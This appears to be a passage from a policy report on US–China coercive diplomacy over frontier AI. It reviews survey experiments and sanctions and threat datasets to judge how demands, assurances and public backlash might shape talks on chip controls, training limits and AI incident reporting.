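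In their theory, power has two opposite effects. A state that would probably win a war is more willing to start one, so others believe its threats. For the same reason, it has less to fear from making another demand later, so others doubt its assurances. Which effect is larger varies by case. A powerful state can reduce doubts about its assurances with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its bargains and leaving alone the states that complied.

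They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative online sample of 1,028 American adults. Respondents read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. Experts in the story took this to mean provocations against American forces nearby.

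The researchers randomly varied whether the United States or China had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide another island chain with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then recommended one of four American replies, ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. They also rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to act against American forces if Washington refused and if it gave in. The table gives the average effects in scale points, before controls.

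| What respondents read | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China was militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China had kept its deal with Vietnam | about 0 | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Power therefore made the threat more believable and the assurance less so. China's record of restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist and did not weaken the threat. The effect was modest, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, but it came from a single past episode involving a third country.

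Chinese superiority lowered resistance overall, which counts against the view that strength generally makes coercion harder. Cebul and colleagues point out that the median respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more believable. If a target already takes the threat for granted, they suggest, extra power might mainly damage the assurance and so increase resistance. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

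The experiment also can't show whether a good record reassures people or a bad one alarms them, because no group read a version in which China had no record with Vietnam. This gap matters for AI because Washington and Beijing have made few AI agreements that either could have kept or broken. The respondents were American citizens, not Chinese officials, but the researchers expect officials to think further ahead than the public and so to care at least as much about assurances. They found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers, which gives that view some support.

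### Promising not to exploit a lead in AI

A government that leads in frontier AI will find it especially hard to make a convincing promise of restraint, because the promise concerns power it doesn't yet have. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a commanding lead to threaten their survival, for instance with new weapons or devastating cyberattacks. They think it far from clear that any lead in AI could give a country such power, but fear of it could prompt a rival to attack first, and they aim to make that less likely.

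The same fear would give China a reason to reject a milder demand, such as a limit on training. Pauly notes that when Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications, which left it less able to refuse the next demand. A limit on training could weaken China in the same way if the United States broke its promises.

Patell and Guest show why a government can't prove its good intentions by making an immediate sacrifice, such as spending heavily on research that benefits its rival. Suppose the leading state would lose 20 units if its rival attacked. An aggressive government would gain 100 by exploiting the state's lead, while a restrained one would gain nothing. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to prevent the attack. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the same loss and keep its chance of gaining 100. An aggressive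 government would therefore match any payment that a restrained one was willing to make, so the payment would not help the rival work out the government's intentions.

A promise can work better if the state faces a penalty only for breaking it. If the leading state would lose 60 units by breaking its promise and gain 40 by exploiting its lead, even an aggressive government keeps its word, and the rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. But if AI advances and the gain grows to 100, the same government would break the promise. In Patell and Guest's model, such a promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the most aggressive government's gain. An assurance that is convincing this year could therefore be worthless in three years, even if nobody's intentions change.

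The usual penalties for breaking a promise may also shrink as a state's lead in AI grows. American voters might forgive a president for breaking his word to a rival if doing so made the country stronger, and foreign governments would have few ways to punish a state that no longer needed them. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes a similar problem for any state that is gaining power. Such a state has reason to behave well while others can still constrain it, whatever it plans to do later, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of its intentions. Its threats become more believable, though, because it will be more willing to fight as it grows stronger.

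Leaders change too. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were exploited and 20 if it attacked first. In the model, it holds back only if it puts the chance that a restrained American government will turn aggressive by the time the United States can exploit its lead at 20 percent or less. Two presidential elections could easily raise the chance above 20 percent.

Patell and Guest suggest several measures Washington could take soon. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike and tighten the rules on reporting covert action. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Each measure would make a promise somewhat harder or more damaging to break, though none would be enough alone. Some could also cause alarm, since new oversight rules for AI-derived weapons might lead others to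 think such weapons were close.

A more drastic idea is to keep many American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its commitment. This penalty would not depend on voters disapproving of the breach. But losing the chips might still matter less than the gains from a commanding lead, and a government powerful enough to break the promise might be able to take them back by force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

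All this applies to a rival that is certain both that the United States will get a decisive lead and that it wants to exploit it. A real government would be unsure of both, so a weaker assurance might be enough to stop it from attacking. It might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the assurance would only have to last until then.

### What an assurance costs the state that gives it

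A demanding state that offers assurances too early may give away its leverage. If Washington rules out new chip sanctions before Beijing has agreed to anything, Beijing can accept the promise and concede nothing. Pauly grants that reassuring gestures can make a government look irresolute. He also reports that fear led Iran to scale back its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. But some of the work continued in more deniable forms, and Iran's leaders then began sounding out their opponents for assurances.

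The experiment on the Diaoyu Islands can't settle this. It found that a record of restraint didn't weaken China's threat, but every respondent read the same promise from the Chinese leader at the same point in the crisis. Having kept past bargains is also different from conceding something in the current one.

The rule at the start of this section suggests when each side of the argument is right. Suppose Beijing sees a 20 percent chance of sanctions if it refuses and a 5 percent chance if it complies. If sanctions would do it 80 units of harm, it will accept concessions that do less than 12. If Washington makes the threat more believable and the chances rise to 60 and 10 percent, the limit rises to 40, so the stronger threat helps even though it weakens the assurance that compliance will prevent sanctions. But if the chances start at 90 and 60 percent, the limit is 24, and making the threat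 certain would add at most 8. Cutting the chance of sanctions after compliance to 20 percent would raise the limit to 56. On chips, Beijing is probably closer to the case that starts at 90 and 60 percent, because Washington has restricted sales before and few people doubt that it would do so again.

Yoder adds that reassurance is worth offering only if a distrustful target can protect itself in ways that hurt the state making the demand. China can do this by building its own chips and training models faster. Against a country with no such options, a demanding state would do better to look as resolute as possible.

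Washington could also keep most of its leverage by making the assurance conditional. It might promise no new sanctions for six months at a time and renew the promise as long as incident reports keep arriving. Xiao's proposed pause has no such condition, but it would be so short that neither government would give up much.

Publicity may strengthen an assurance even when it makes a demand less likely to succeed. Cebul and colleagues describe a model by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus in which audience costs make public assurances believable. That would favour making the demand in private and announcing in public the limits of what the demanding state will ask for. But if American voters readily excuse a president's reversals, Beijing has reason to discount his public promises of restraint as well as his public threats.

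## Survey experiments: how citizens respond to foreign pressure

The earlier example used an illustrative figure of 15 units for what the Chinese leadership lost at home by giving in to a public American demand. No survey could measure the true loss, but a survey experiment can show whether foreign pressure makes citizens more determined to resist and whether they think less of leaders who give in.

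Governments use threats to weaken a target's resolve. When a threat or harm strengthens that resolve instead, political scientists call the effect provocation. American support for war with Japan jumped after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, but such cases are hard to interpret. The attack may have made Americans more determined, or many of them may already have preferred war to Japanese dominance of Asia, and the attack only showed them that they had to choose.

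Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tried to separate these possibilities with an experiment on 1,761 Americans recruited in February 2016 through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Everyone read about a tense dispute in which the United States claimed the right to conduct military operations in the East China Sea and China wanted to restrict American access. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. Two other groups read that a Chinese plane had made several dangerous passes at an American one, ending in a fatal collision for one group and a near miss for the other. The last group read that an American pilot had died in a storm on a routine flight.

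The attack raised the share of respondents willing to use force for the American claim from 40 to 64 percent. The share who would accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42 to 58 percent, and the share who would accept some American military deaths rose from 27 to 38 percent. These effects were six to ten times as large as the effect of changing whether the story described the American military as superior or inferior to China's.

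People also learn something about the attacker from an attack, and respondents who read about one did think China's intentions were more aggressive. The collision scenario avoided this problem because the Chinese pilot flew just as recklessly in the near miss. The two versions differed only in luck, and respondents drew much the same conclusions from both about China's intentions and strength. Yet 58 percent were willing to use force after the collision, compared with 46 percent after the near miss. Respondents were also more willing to accept economic losses after the collision. Their tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war also rose, but those effects were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

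The death in the storm changed none of these attitudes, so losing something in a dispute doesn't by itself make people more committed to it. Dafoe and colleagues think the difference is due to honour, the felt duty to answer an injury, and reputation, the fear that giving way will invite more. After the attack and the collision, respondents cared more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, but the evidence that they cared more about America's reputation was weaker.

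The experiment tested reactions to a fatal collision, however, not to a verbal demand. Every group read that China wanted to restrict American access, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that information. The researchers rely on historical cases to assess the effect of words. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats, and the American public reacted with fury and called for a stronger military. The researchers infer from such cases that pressure provokes more when it is explicit, public, insulting and deliberate, but they did not vary these features in the experiment. For frontier AI, the experiment is therefore a better guide to how the public would react to an accident than to a speech. If a Chinese AI agent disabled an American hospital's computers and patients died, Americans might harden towards China even if they believed nobody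 had intended it.

### What a demand tells people about the rival

American politicians long accused China of holding down the value of its currency to make its exports cheap. In *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020) used this dispute for a survey experiment on Chinese internet users, which comes closer to measuring the effect of a demand. They considered three ways American threats might change opinion: by altering what people stood to gain or lose, by arousing their national identity, or by giving them new information about who benefits from the policy. They found strong support for the third. American pressure can reduce Chinese support for a policy change because people revise their beliefs about who would win and lose from it.

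This reaction can be perfectly sensible. Take a Chinese citizen who sees a 60 percent chance that slower AI training would benefit both countries and a 40 percent chance that it would benefit only the United States. She thinks Washington would be 90 percent likely to demand a slowdown if only Americans gained, and 50 percent likely if both countries did. Once Washington makes the demand, she has to weigh two possibilities:

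*only the United States gains: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36*

*both countries gain: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30*

She now puts the chance that both countries gain at 0.30 out of 0.66, or about 45 percent. She has gone from favouring a slowdown to doubting it, although nobody has insulted or threatened her. If she had trusted Washington more, the same demand could have had the opposite effect. Suppose she thought Washington was 80 percent likely to ask for a slowdown that helped both countries and 40 percent likely to ask for one that helped only the United States. The demand would then have raised her estimate from 60 to 75 percent.

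On this explanation, the damage depends mostly on who makes the demand. The explanation is incomplete, because Americans hardened after the collision without learning anything about China's intentions. But most diplomatic demands do reveal what a rival wants, which is a particular problem in AI because ordinary citizens have few other ways to judge who would gain from a technical limit.

### American tariffs and Chinese support for cooperation

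In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2022) studied how Chinese internet users reacted to American tariffs. They ran three online surveys of about 3,000 people each. Some respondents, chosen at random, first read a short reminder that the United States had raised its trade barriers. All respondents then said what China should do with its own barriers, from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot).

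| Survey | Effect of the reminder on support for open trade | Wanted higher barriers, without the reminder | Wanted higher barriers, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | −0.7 points | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | −0.7 points | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | −0.9 points | 52% | 70% |

The reminder had about the same effect during a truce, in an escalating trade war and under a new American president, which is impressive for a sentence or two about events most respondents already knew of. But opinion changed more among people who read no reminder. Between the first two surveys, Washington sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods and put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist, and the share of this group wanting higher barriers rose from 13 to 53 percent. This comparison isn't randomized, and other events may have contributed, but it suggests that actual penalties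 change public opinion far more than mentioning them in a survey does.

In a parallel experiment in the first two surveys, Steinberg and Tan reminded some respondents of American restrictions on high-technology products. The reminder made them much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. Of these results, this is the closest to the dispute over chips. But the reminders described harm that Washington had already done, and they didn't say what China would have to do to end it. The responses therefore show how people react to pressure in general, and only indirectly how they react to a demand.

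Respondents reacted in much the same way whether they were reminded that Washington had singled out China or that it had raised tariffs on all its main trading partners. If the same holds for AI, Washington would gain little goodwill by writing a chip rule that never mentions China but obviously affects it. Citing shared rules did help somewhat, as respondents who also read that retaliating would violate World Trade Organization rules were 0.4 points more favourable to open trade than those who read only about the tariffs.

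The reaction isn't limited to China either. In December 2019, days after President Trump announced tariffs on Argentine steel and aluminium, Steinberg and Tan surveyed 1,216 Argentines. Reminding respondents of the tariffs cut the share who supported freer trade by 7.6 percentage points.

People might turn against trade after foreign tariffs because they want to hit back at the country responsible, which is direct reciprocity. They might also become less cooperative with everyone after one country treats them badly, which is generalized reciprocity. In the 2021 survey, the wish to raise barriers against the United States in particular accounted for only about 9 percent of the fall in support for trade. Steinberg and Tan take the rest as a sign of generalized reciprocity.

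That 9 percent may well be too low. The researchers asked about trade in general before asking about trade with the United States, and they estimate that the reverse order could have raised the share to as much as 40 percent. Support for trade with the United States was also just 2.6 out of 10 among people who saw no reminder, so it had little room to fall. Still, the finding is a warning for AI diplomacy, because pressure from Washington might make the Chinese public less keen on an international safety body or on joint research with Europeans, even though neither the body nor the Europeans had offended it.

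A fall of less than a point on an eleven-point scale can leave the majority view unchanged. In *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, Dong, Kafura and colleagues report a survey from April to June 2025, during another tariff war with the United States. Respondents still said that trade was good for the economy and that China should pursue a policy of global free trade.

### Gentle messages from a distrusted government

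If citizens resist a demand because of what it reveals about a rival's interests, wording it politely shouldn't help much. Davies, Edney and Williams (2025), in *Public Opinion and China's Strategic Communication*, tested this on 3,125 British adults in November 2021. The Chinese state-owned company China General Nuclear was then helping to build the Hinkley Point nuclear power station, and Britain was considering whether to remove it from the project. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read either no argument or one of the Chinese government's arguments, taken from articles in China Daily, an official English-language newspaper.

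One message was a threat that China would invest less in Britain if the company had to leave. In the other three, the Chinese government only pointed out consequences for Britain: the project would run late and supply less energy, the country would miss its carbon emissions targets, or the power station would become more expensive. Respondents then said on a five-point scale whether they would support ending the contract.

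The threat backfired, and so did the messages on energy and emissions. The message about expense had no clear effect. Davies and colleagues had expected threats to do worse than persuasion, but they found no real difference. Responses depended on how people already saw China. Among those who considered it a very large threat to national security, each message reduced agreement with China's position by between 19 and 25 percent relative to people who had read no message. Among those who saw a fairly large threat, the drop was 8 or 9 percent. People who saw little or no threat mostly didn't react, although the message on emissions made the least worried group 14 percent more favourable.

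The extra hostility among people who fear China must have come from learning what Beijing wanted, not just from seeing China mentioned, because the group that read no message also saw the Chinese company's name and answered the same question. This fits the information explanation well. Respondents' views of how much China mattered to the British economy made no difference, which is discouraging for a government that hopes to persuade people by reminding them what they stand to lose.

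Some respondents also read an American warning that Chinese involvement would damage Britain's alliance with the United States. It didn't persuade them. Although the warning was also a threat, it came from an ally and provoked no backlash, perhaps because people drew no sinister conclusion from it. The comparison isn't clean, because the Americans wanted the opposite outcome and many respondents were already suspicious of the Chinese company.

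Perceptions of threat divide people in Taiwan too. *Stand up like a Taiwanese* (2023) found that those who saw a high threat from Beijing preferred to resist it with the help of other powers, while those who saw a low threat preferred to cooperate with it. Whether pressure backfires with a whole population may therefore depend on how many people already regard the sender as dangerous.

Davies and colleagues review research on economic sanctions, which is just as mixed. After China punished South Korea for hosting an American missile defence system, South Koreans became more supportive of the system but kept buying Chinese goods. In survey experiments in Russia, sanctions made Vladimir Putin's supporters rally against the country imposing them, while his critics turned further against both the government and the policy that prompted them. A foreign government can hope for some help from citizens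 who already oppose the policy it wants changed. On AI, those might be Chinese researchers who already want stricter safety rules, though the foreign government's support could make them look like agents of a rival.

### Do citizens punish leaders for giving in?

A public may resent foreign pressure and still prefer a deal to a long fight. *External coercion and public support* (Yue, 2025) examined this choice during the US-China trade war, using surveys of Chinese internet users in August 2018 and January 2019. According to *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue, 2021), the dissertation behind the article, the first survey had 2,110 respondents and the second had 1,398, of whom 1,012 had also taken the first. Respondents read one of several possible endings to the dispute and rated the Chinese government's handling of it from 1 to 5.

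In August, respondents rated the government 0.63 points higher if it stood firm throughout than if it gave in after American tariffs had taken effect. By January, when the tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods had been in place for over three months, the gap was 0.40. Respondents still valued China's reputation for toughness but worried more about the economic damage of carrying on. The scenarios changed slightly between the surveys to keep up with events, so the new wording may explain part of the decline.

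The average hides a large division among respondents. In January, those with more hostile views of the United States still clearly preferred standing firm, but those with milder views no longer did, because their economic worries now balanced their concern for China's reputation. Time can therefore soften the public's initial defiance, but only among people who aren't strongly hostile to begin with.

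These results give some support to the idea that a leader loses public approval by conceding to foreign pressure. They fit less well with the view that the loss comes from breaking a promise. When China publicly promised to stand firm and then conceded in negotiations, respondents rated the government no lower than when it conceded without a promise. They rated it 0.14 points lower when it held out, suffered the tariffs and then conceded than when it conceded at once.

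A Chinese leader who expects to yield on AI would thus do better to yield early. But the comparison with tariffs may overstate how well public pressure would work on AI, because tariffs threaten jobs that people can see. Chip controls slow down a handful of companies, and most citizens may never notice the loss, so they have less reason to tire of resisting. Respondents also knew about the concession in every version of the story. The gap of 0.63 therefore combines dislike of the concession itself with dislike of seeing the government obey, and we can't use it to estimate how much disapproval Chinese leaders would have avoided if the demand had been secret.

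Governments also influence how much public anger they face. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, studied Chinese opinion with two survey experiments and a comparison based on actual American naval patrols in the South China Sea. Leaders who draw attention to a foreign provocation, whether real, exaggerated or remembered, face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. By attacking the September appeal for an AI slowdown, Chinese state media may have made a later concession on training speed harder to justify to the Chinese public.

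But Chinese leaders have ways to calm the public. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) found that Chinese citizens disapproved when their government explicitly threatened force and did nothing. They approved of vague tough talk even when nothing followed, and of holding back now for the sake of success later. Beijing could likewise defend a limit on AI training as a way to gain time for its chip industry.

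*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) describes a 2015 survey experiment in China that used a hypothetical conflict with Japan to test other ways for leaders to back down. The results suggest that leaders could reduce public pressure by invoking China's peaceful identity, stressing the economic damage of war, accepting United Nations mediation, or using economic sanctions instead of force. American military threats may make the public more hostile. Mediation helps because the government can say it is responding to an international body and not to its opponent. An AI agreement first proposed by the United Nations might have the same advantage over an American demand with identical terms.

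### Resisting in order to keep a choice

People sometimes refuse a request simply because someone has tried to take a decision away from them. Psychologists call this reactance. When people feel that one of their freedoms is threatened, they want to restore it, often by doing what they've been told not to do. A teenager who had no plans to go out may want to go as soon as a parent forbids it.

Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman's *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023) uses reactance to explain why targets resist threats. Davies and colleagues cite it for the point that an open threat can increase public resistance to what the threatening state wants. Honour and reputation matter most when others are watching, so a private demand should do less harm. But reactance doesn't require an audience, so an official can resent an ultimatum in a confidential letter as much as one made on television.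 If reactance is strong among negotiators, privacy will solve less of the problem than the models of secret diplomacy suggest.

The wording of a demand may affect how citizens respond to it. In experiments on individuals, Pavey and colleagues (2021) found that messages telling people not to do something provoked more reactance than messages telling them to do something, partly because people saw prohibitions as less legitimate. The difference was larger when the message came from an authoritative source. A prohibition removes an option, while an instruction to act usually leaves people some choice about how to comply.

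Applied to states, this finding is more useful for choosing between versions of the same demand than between different demands. Washington could ask Beijing to notify it before a large training run, for example, rather than forbid unannounced runs. The finding would also favour asking for incident reports over telling a country to stop training larger models, but stopping would be a far greater loss for the target, even if the demand were reworded as "keep your models below this size". In the same experiments, people showed less reactance after an exercise that affirmed their self-worth. Diplomatic language that acknowledges China as a leading AI power may have a similar effect, although a government isn't a person and can't do such an exercise.

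### When a tougher threat works better

Tougher wording sometimes works better than soft wording. American survey respondents find a precise threat more believable than a vague one. An angry leader can be more convincing than a calm one, because listeners infer that such a leader cares less about the damage a conflict would do. In crises between 1946 and 1996, threats also succeeded more often when leaders expressed anger. Threats without anger had little credibility and could backfire.

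The historical pattern should be read with some caution, since leaders may show anger mainly over issues on which they would act. The experimental result doesn't have that weakness, and it points to a trade-off, because an insult can both anger the target and convince it that the danger is real. In the acceptance rule, toughness raises both the expected loss from refusing and the political damage from conceding. Most experiments on credibility measure only the first effect, and most experiments on provocation measure the second or a mixture of both. A respondent might well say that an angry threat is believable and also that her country should defy it.

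Being precise about the penalty can be useful without adding to the humiliation. If Washington tells Beijing exactly which chip licences it will suspend and when, Beijing can work out the consequences of refusing. Being precise about what the target must do is riskier. If everyone knows that China had to file a report by Friday, they can also tell whether it obeyed. Some vagueness about the required action lets a government comply and describe the move as its own idea, though the two sides may later disagree about whether it complied.

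*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, an experiment on 1,203 Americans, found that public threats were only slightly more credible than private ones. That advantage varied with domestic conditions, such as how hawkish the leader's public was and how unpopular the leader was. There is little other experimental evidence that publicity makes threats more believable.

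Survey respondents find leaders *less* believable when they say they must act because their country's reputation is at stake than when they give other reasons. Officials often make this kind of argument about AI, saying that their country can't risk looking weak in front of its rival. An official who says this tells the target that the dispute is about prestige, without making the threat more credible.

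### What each explanation implies for wording

The explanations overlap, and several may operate at once. But they suggest different remedies, and they disagree about whether a private demand would help.

| Explanation | Why people resist | What should reduce resistance | Would a private demand help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour and reputation | Giving way looks weak | Respectful language, a mediator, an apology for past harm | Yes, as long as it stays secret |
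| Information | The demand suggests that a rival would gain | Accepting the same limit oneself, or a messenger the target trusts | Among the public, yes; among officials, no |
| Direct reciprocity | People want to answer harm with harm | Lifting an earlier penalty | Only a little, if the penalties remain visible |
| Generalized reciprocity | Bad treatment makes people less cooperative with everyone | Shared rules that both sides keep | Only a little, for the same reason |
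| Reactance | The demand takes away a choice | Offering options, and asking for an action instead of forbidding one | Probably not |

The British results count against relying on respectful language alone. Three of the four Chinese messages were polite and told people what Britain stood to lose, but none of the three helped overall. According to the information explanation, this is because a distrusted government can't make its argument more believable by explaining it better. The government making the demand might persuade people by accepting the same limit, since a government that only wanted to hold its rival back would be less willing to restrict itself too. None of the messages tested in Britain did this, so the support for this remedy is theoretical.

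The information explanation fits the collision experiment less well, because luck alone decided whether the pilot lived. Honour is the more convincing explanation there, which suggests that the balance between the two explanations varies with the subject. Anger probably matters most where people have died or a flag has come down. Most citizens have no feelings about a technical rule on training or testing until someone tells them whom it benefits, so a foreign demand may be their main source of information. Demands over AI are mostly technical, so the currency and nuclear power experiments are better guides than the collision experiment.

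Washington could seek incident reports by announcing that China must stop hiding AI accidents or lose access to more chips. It could instead propose that both governments report serious accidents within 48 hours, each deciding whether to do so directly or through a third country. The second version avoids an accusation, commits Washington to the same duty and lets Beijing choose how to report, so it should do better on honour, information and reactance. But it doesn't address direct reciprocity. As long as existing chip controls remain in force, many Chinese citizens will think their country has something to retaliate for, however carefully Washington phrases its proposal.

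The second version also contains no threat, so a government that didn't want to report would have little reason to agree. Washington could privately state a precise penalty and keep the public proposal mutual. That would preserve some of the pressure while giving the Chinese public less to resent. None of the experiments described here tested this combination, and an official who reacts badly to ultimatums might still refuse.

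### From survey respondents to negotiators

Survey respondents spend a few minutes on an imaginary or simplified dispute and bear no responsibility for what happens next, while a negotiator has intelligence reports, advisers and months to think. She can also trade a concession on incident reports for one on chips, whereas respondents usually have to judge one issue on its own. The surveys also measure opinion moments after people have read about the pressure, so they may record anger that fades before the talks begin.

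Public opinion can still affect how governments negotiate. Davies and colleagues cite an experiment in which British members of parliament took poll results into account when deciding whether to send naval forces to the South China Sea. Steinberg and Tan report that the Chinese government invited public comments in 2018 on how to respond to Trump's tariff threats, and later said that public opinion supported its decision to retaliate. The government may have wanted to retaliate anyway and used public opinion as a convenient justification. Even so, officials who cite the public's anger to foreigners must take some care not to look indifferent to it at home.

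Officials may not be calmer than the people they govern. Weiss compared five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites. Attitudes were more hawkish than dovish overall, and internet users and elites were the more hawkish groups. Most of the Chinese experiments used online samples, so they may overstate the general public's anger while giving a fair idea of the anger among people with influence. The British study also suggests that officials may react strongly, because backlash was strongest among people who saw China as a very large threat, and the American and Chinese officials who handle AI are likely to see each other's country that way.

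The harder problem is predicting a state's negotiating terms from public opinion. A fall of 0.63 points in approval might persuade a nervous leader to reject inspectors, while a secure one might ignore it. In these surveys, researchers also ask whether people approve of yielding, or how much they would risk to avoid it, but seldom which of several agreements they would accept. A Chinese citizen who is furious about an American demand to slow AI training could still be content with a hotline for AI accidents, but researchers would learn this only by asking about the hotline.

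## Datasets and archives: how often demands have worked

Records of past disputes show what governments did after a rival made a demand, so they are more direct evidence of how negotiators behave than citizens' answers to researchers. But to calculate a success rate, researchers must decide what counts as a demand and how much the target must concede for it to succeed. Suppose Washington demands that Beijing report AI incidents and admit inspectors, and Beijing agrees only to report incidents. One researcher would call this a failure because Washington didn't get everything it demanded. Another would call it a success because Beijing conceded something. A third would judge the outcome by which government got more of what it wanted. The main datasets are split among these three rules, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

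### Military threats

Sechser collected 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded a specific material change from another and threatened force if it refused, either in words or by moving troops as it made the demand. He left out threats between states already at war, and demands too vague for the target to know what it had to do. Demands made together under one threat count once, so a long list that Japan presented to China in 1936 is a single episode. Britain and France appear several times over German reparations because they threatened force anew each time.

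Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 percent. Sechser recorded partial compliance separately but counted it as failure when he calculated this rate, so threatening states gained something more often than that. He also recorded separately anything the threatening state took by force, so the demand that Iraq leave Kuwait counts as a failure even though the United States and its allies drove Iraq out in 1991.

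These results rule out the strongest claim against public demands, that publicity always makes them fail. Sechser found news reports from the time for more than 90 percent of the episodes. Even if every unreported threat succeeded, so did more than 60 threats in disputes that the press covered. But he had too few unreported cases to show whether the targets in those disputes would have conceded more readily in private.

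Sechser also compared success rates under different conditions.

| Condition | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The threatening state outspent the target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| It did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the threatening state had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| It had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| It mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
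| It made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| It was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| It was not | 145 | 42.1% |

Stronger states' demands succeeded less often, as Sechser's theory of reputation predicts, but these states may also have demanded more. Other researchers, using different data, found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises, and Sechser does not reconcile the two findings. Democracies' demands succeeded no more often than other states' did, which is some evidence against the idea that leaders who answer to voters make more believable public threats.

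The largest gap is between threats with a show of force and threats without one. It may mean that words alone seldom persuade a target, or that governments mobilise troops mainly over disputes they are already serious about. Sechser presents all these figures as simple comparisons, without adjusting for other differences between the cases.

He also compares his 41.4 percent success rate with the 59 and 50 percent found in studies of deterrent threats. The difference fits the common view that deterrent threats work better, but the comparison is tentative because states issue the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

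### Territory taken without a demand

A government that can take what it wants does not need to demand it. The political scientist Dan Altman has found that states gain territory far more often by seizing it than by threatening a rival into giving it up. After a seizure, the rival must decide whether to fight for the land.

To compare the success rates of seizing land and demanding it, we need the number of attempts as well as the number of gains. In an invented example, states gain land in 100 of 300 attempts to seize it and in 10 of 20 attempts to win it by threats. Seizing land produces far more gains but works 33 percent of the time, while threats work 50 percent of the time.

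Sechser's data can't resolve the comparison. They include 123 episodes with territorial demands, but some of those demands were only for troops to leave a disputed area, and he did not count seizures made without a demand.

Altman's comparison is more useful for showing which demands governments end up making. The things they have to ask for often require a willing partner. Washington can withhold chips from China without Beijing's agreement, but it needs Beijing's cooperation to get a steady supply of honest incident reports.

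### Economic sanctions: threats and penalties

Washington and Beijing threaten each other over AI with economic penalties, not with invasion. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which states threatened or imposed such penalties to change a target's policy. The penalties took effect in 845 cases, and the other 567 never went beyond threats. Vague threats counted, and so sometimes did draft laws. The researchers searched newspapers and news digests for cases, so they would rarely have found a threat that was made and obeyed in private.

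They knew the outcome of 1,024 cases and measured success in three ways.

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, fully or partly | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gave in, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56.3% |
| The state imposing or threatening sanctions got more of what it wanted than the target did | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

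The same history can therefore yield a success rate of 27 or 56 percent, depending on the definition and on how one counts the unknown outcomes.

Several scholars have argued that threats should work better than imposed sanctions, because a target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before it suffers any damage. Under the broadest definition of success, 262 of the 576 successes came at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions had begun. The published totals don't include how many of the 845 imposed sanctions began with a threat, so threats may have succeeded more or less often than imposed sanctions. The success rate for threats was between 19 percent (262 of 1,412 cases), if all of the imposed sanctions began with a threat, and 46 percent (262 of 567), if none did. Imposed sanctions succeeded in 37 percent of cases (314 of 845). All three percentages count unknown outcomes as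 failures.

A researcher who studied only imposed sanctions would miss nearly half the successes in these totals. Early researchers made a similar mistake. They concentrated on famous cases, which were often famous because they had dragged on for years without result, and concluded that sanctions don't work. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues name selection bias in the older data as one likely reason why studies disagreed about what makes sanctions succeed. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, an article on American foreign aid and sanctions, reports that they used the newer collection and found threats far more effective when the threatened penalty was severe.

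Sanctions also worked more often when several states imposed them. Among cases with a known outcome, the target gave in at least partly in 51 percent of cases with several senders and 31 percent of cases with one sender. A target has fewer ways around a penalty that many of its trading partners impose. But states may also find it easier to form a group against a target that is already isolated, in which case having several senders explains less of the difference.

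### Criticism from friends and rivals

In the Universal Periodic Review, a United Nations procedure that began in 2008, governments publicly recommend changes to one another's human rights practices. The government under review must declare which recommendations it supports. There is no penalty for refusing, so the recommendations are demands without threats, like most of what governments have said to each other about AI safety.

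Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 of these recommendations. Governments accepted 96 percent of those that praised them or asked for very little, such as sharing good practices, and 84 percent of those that encouraged general effort, but only 56 percent of those that asked them to change their behaviour.

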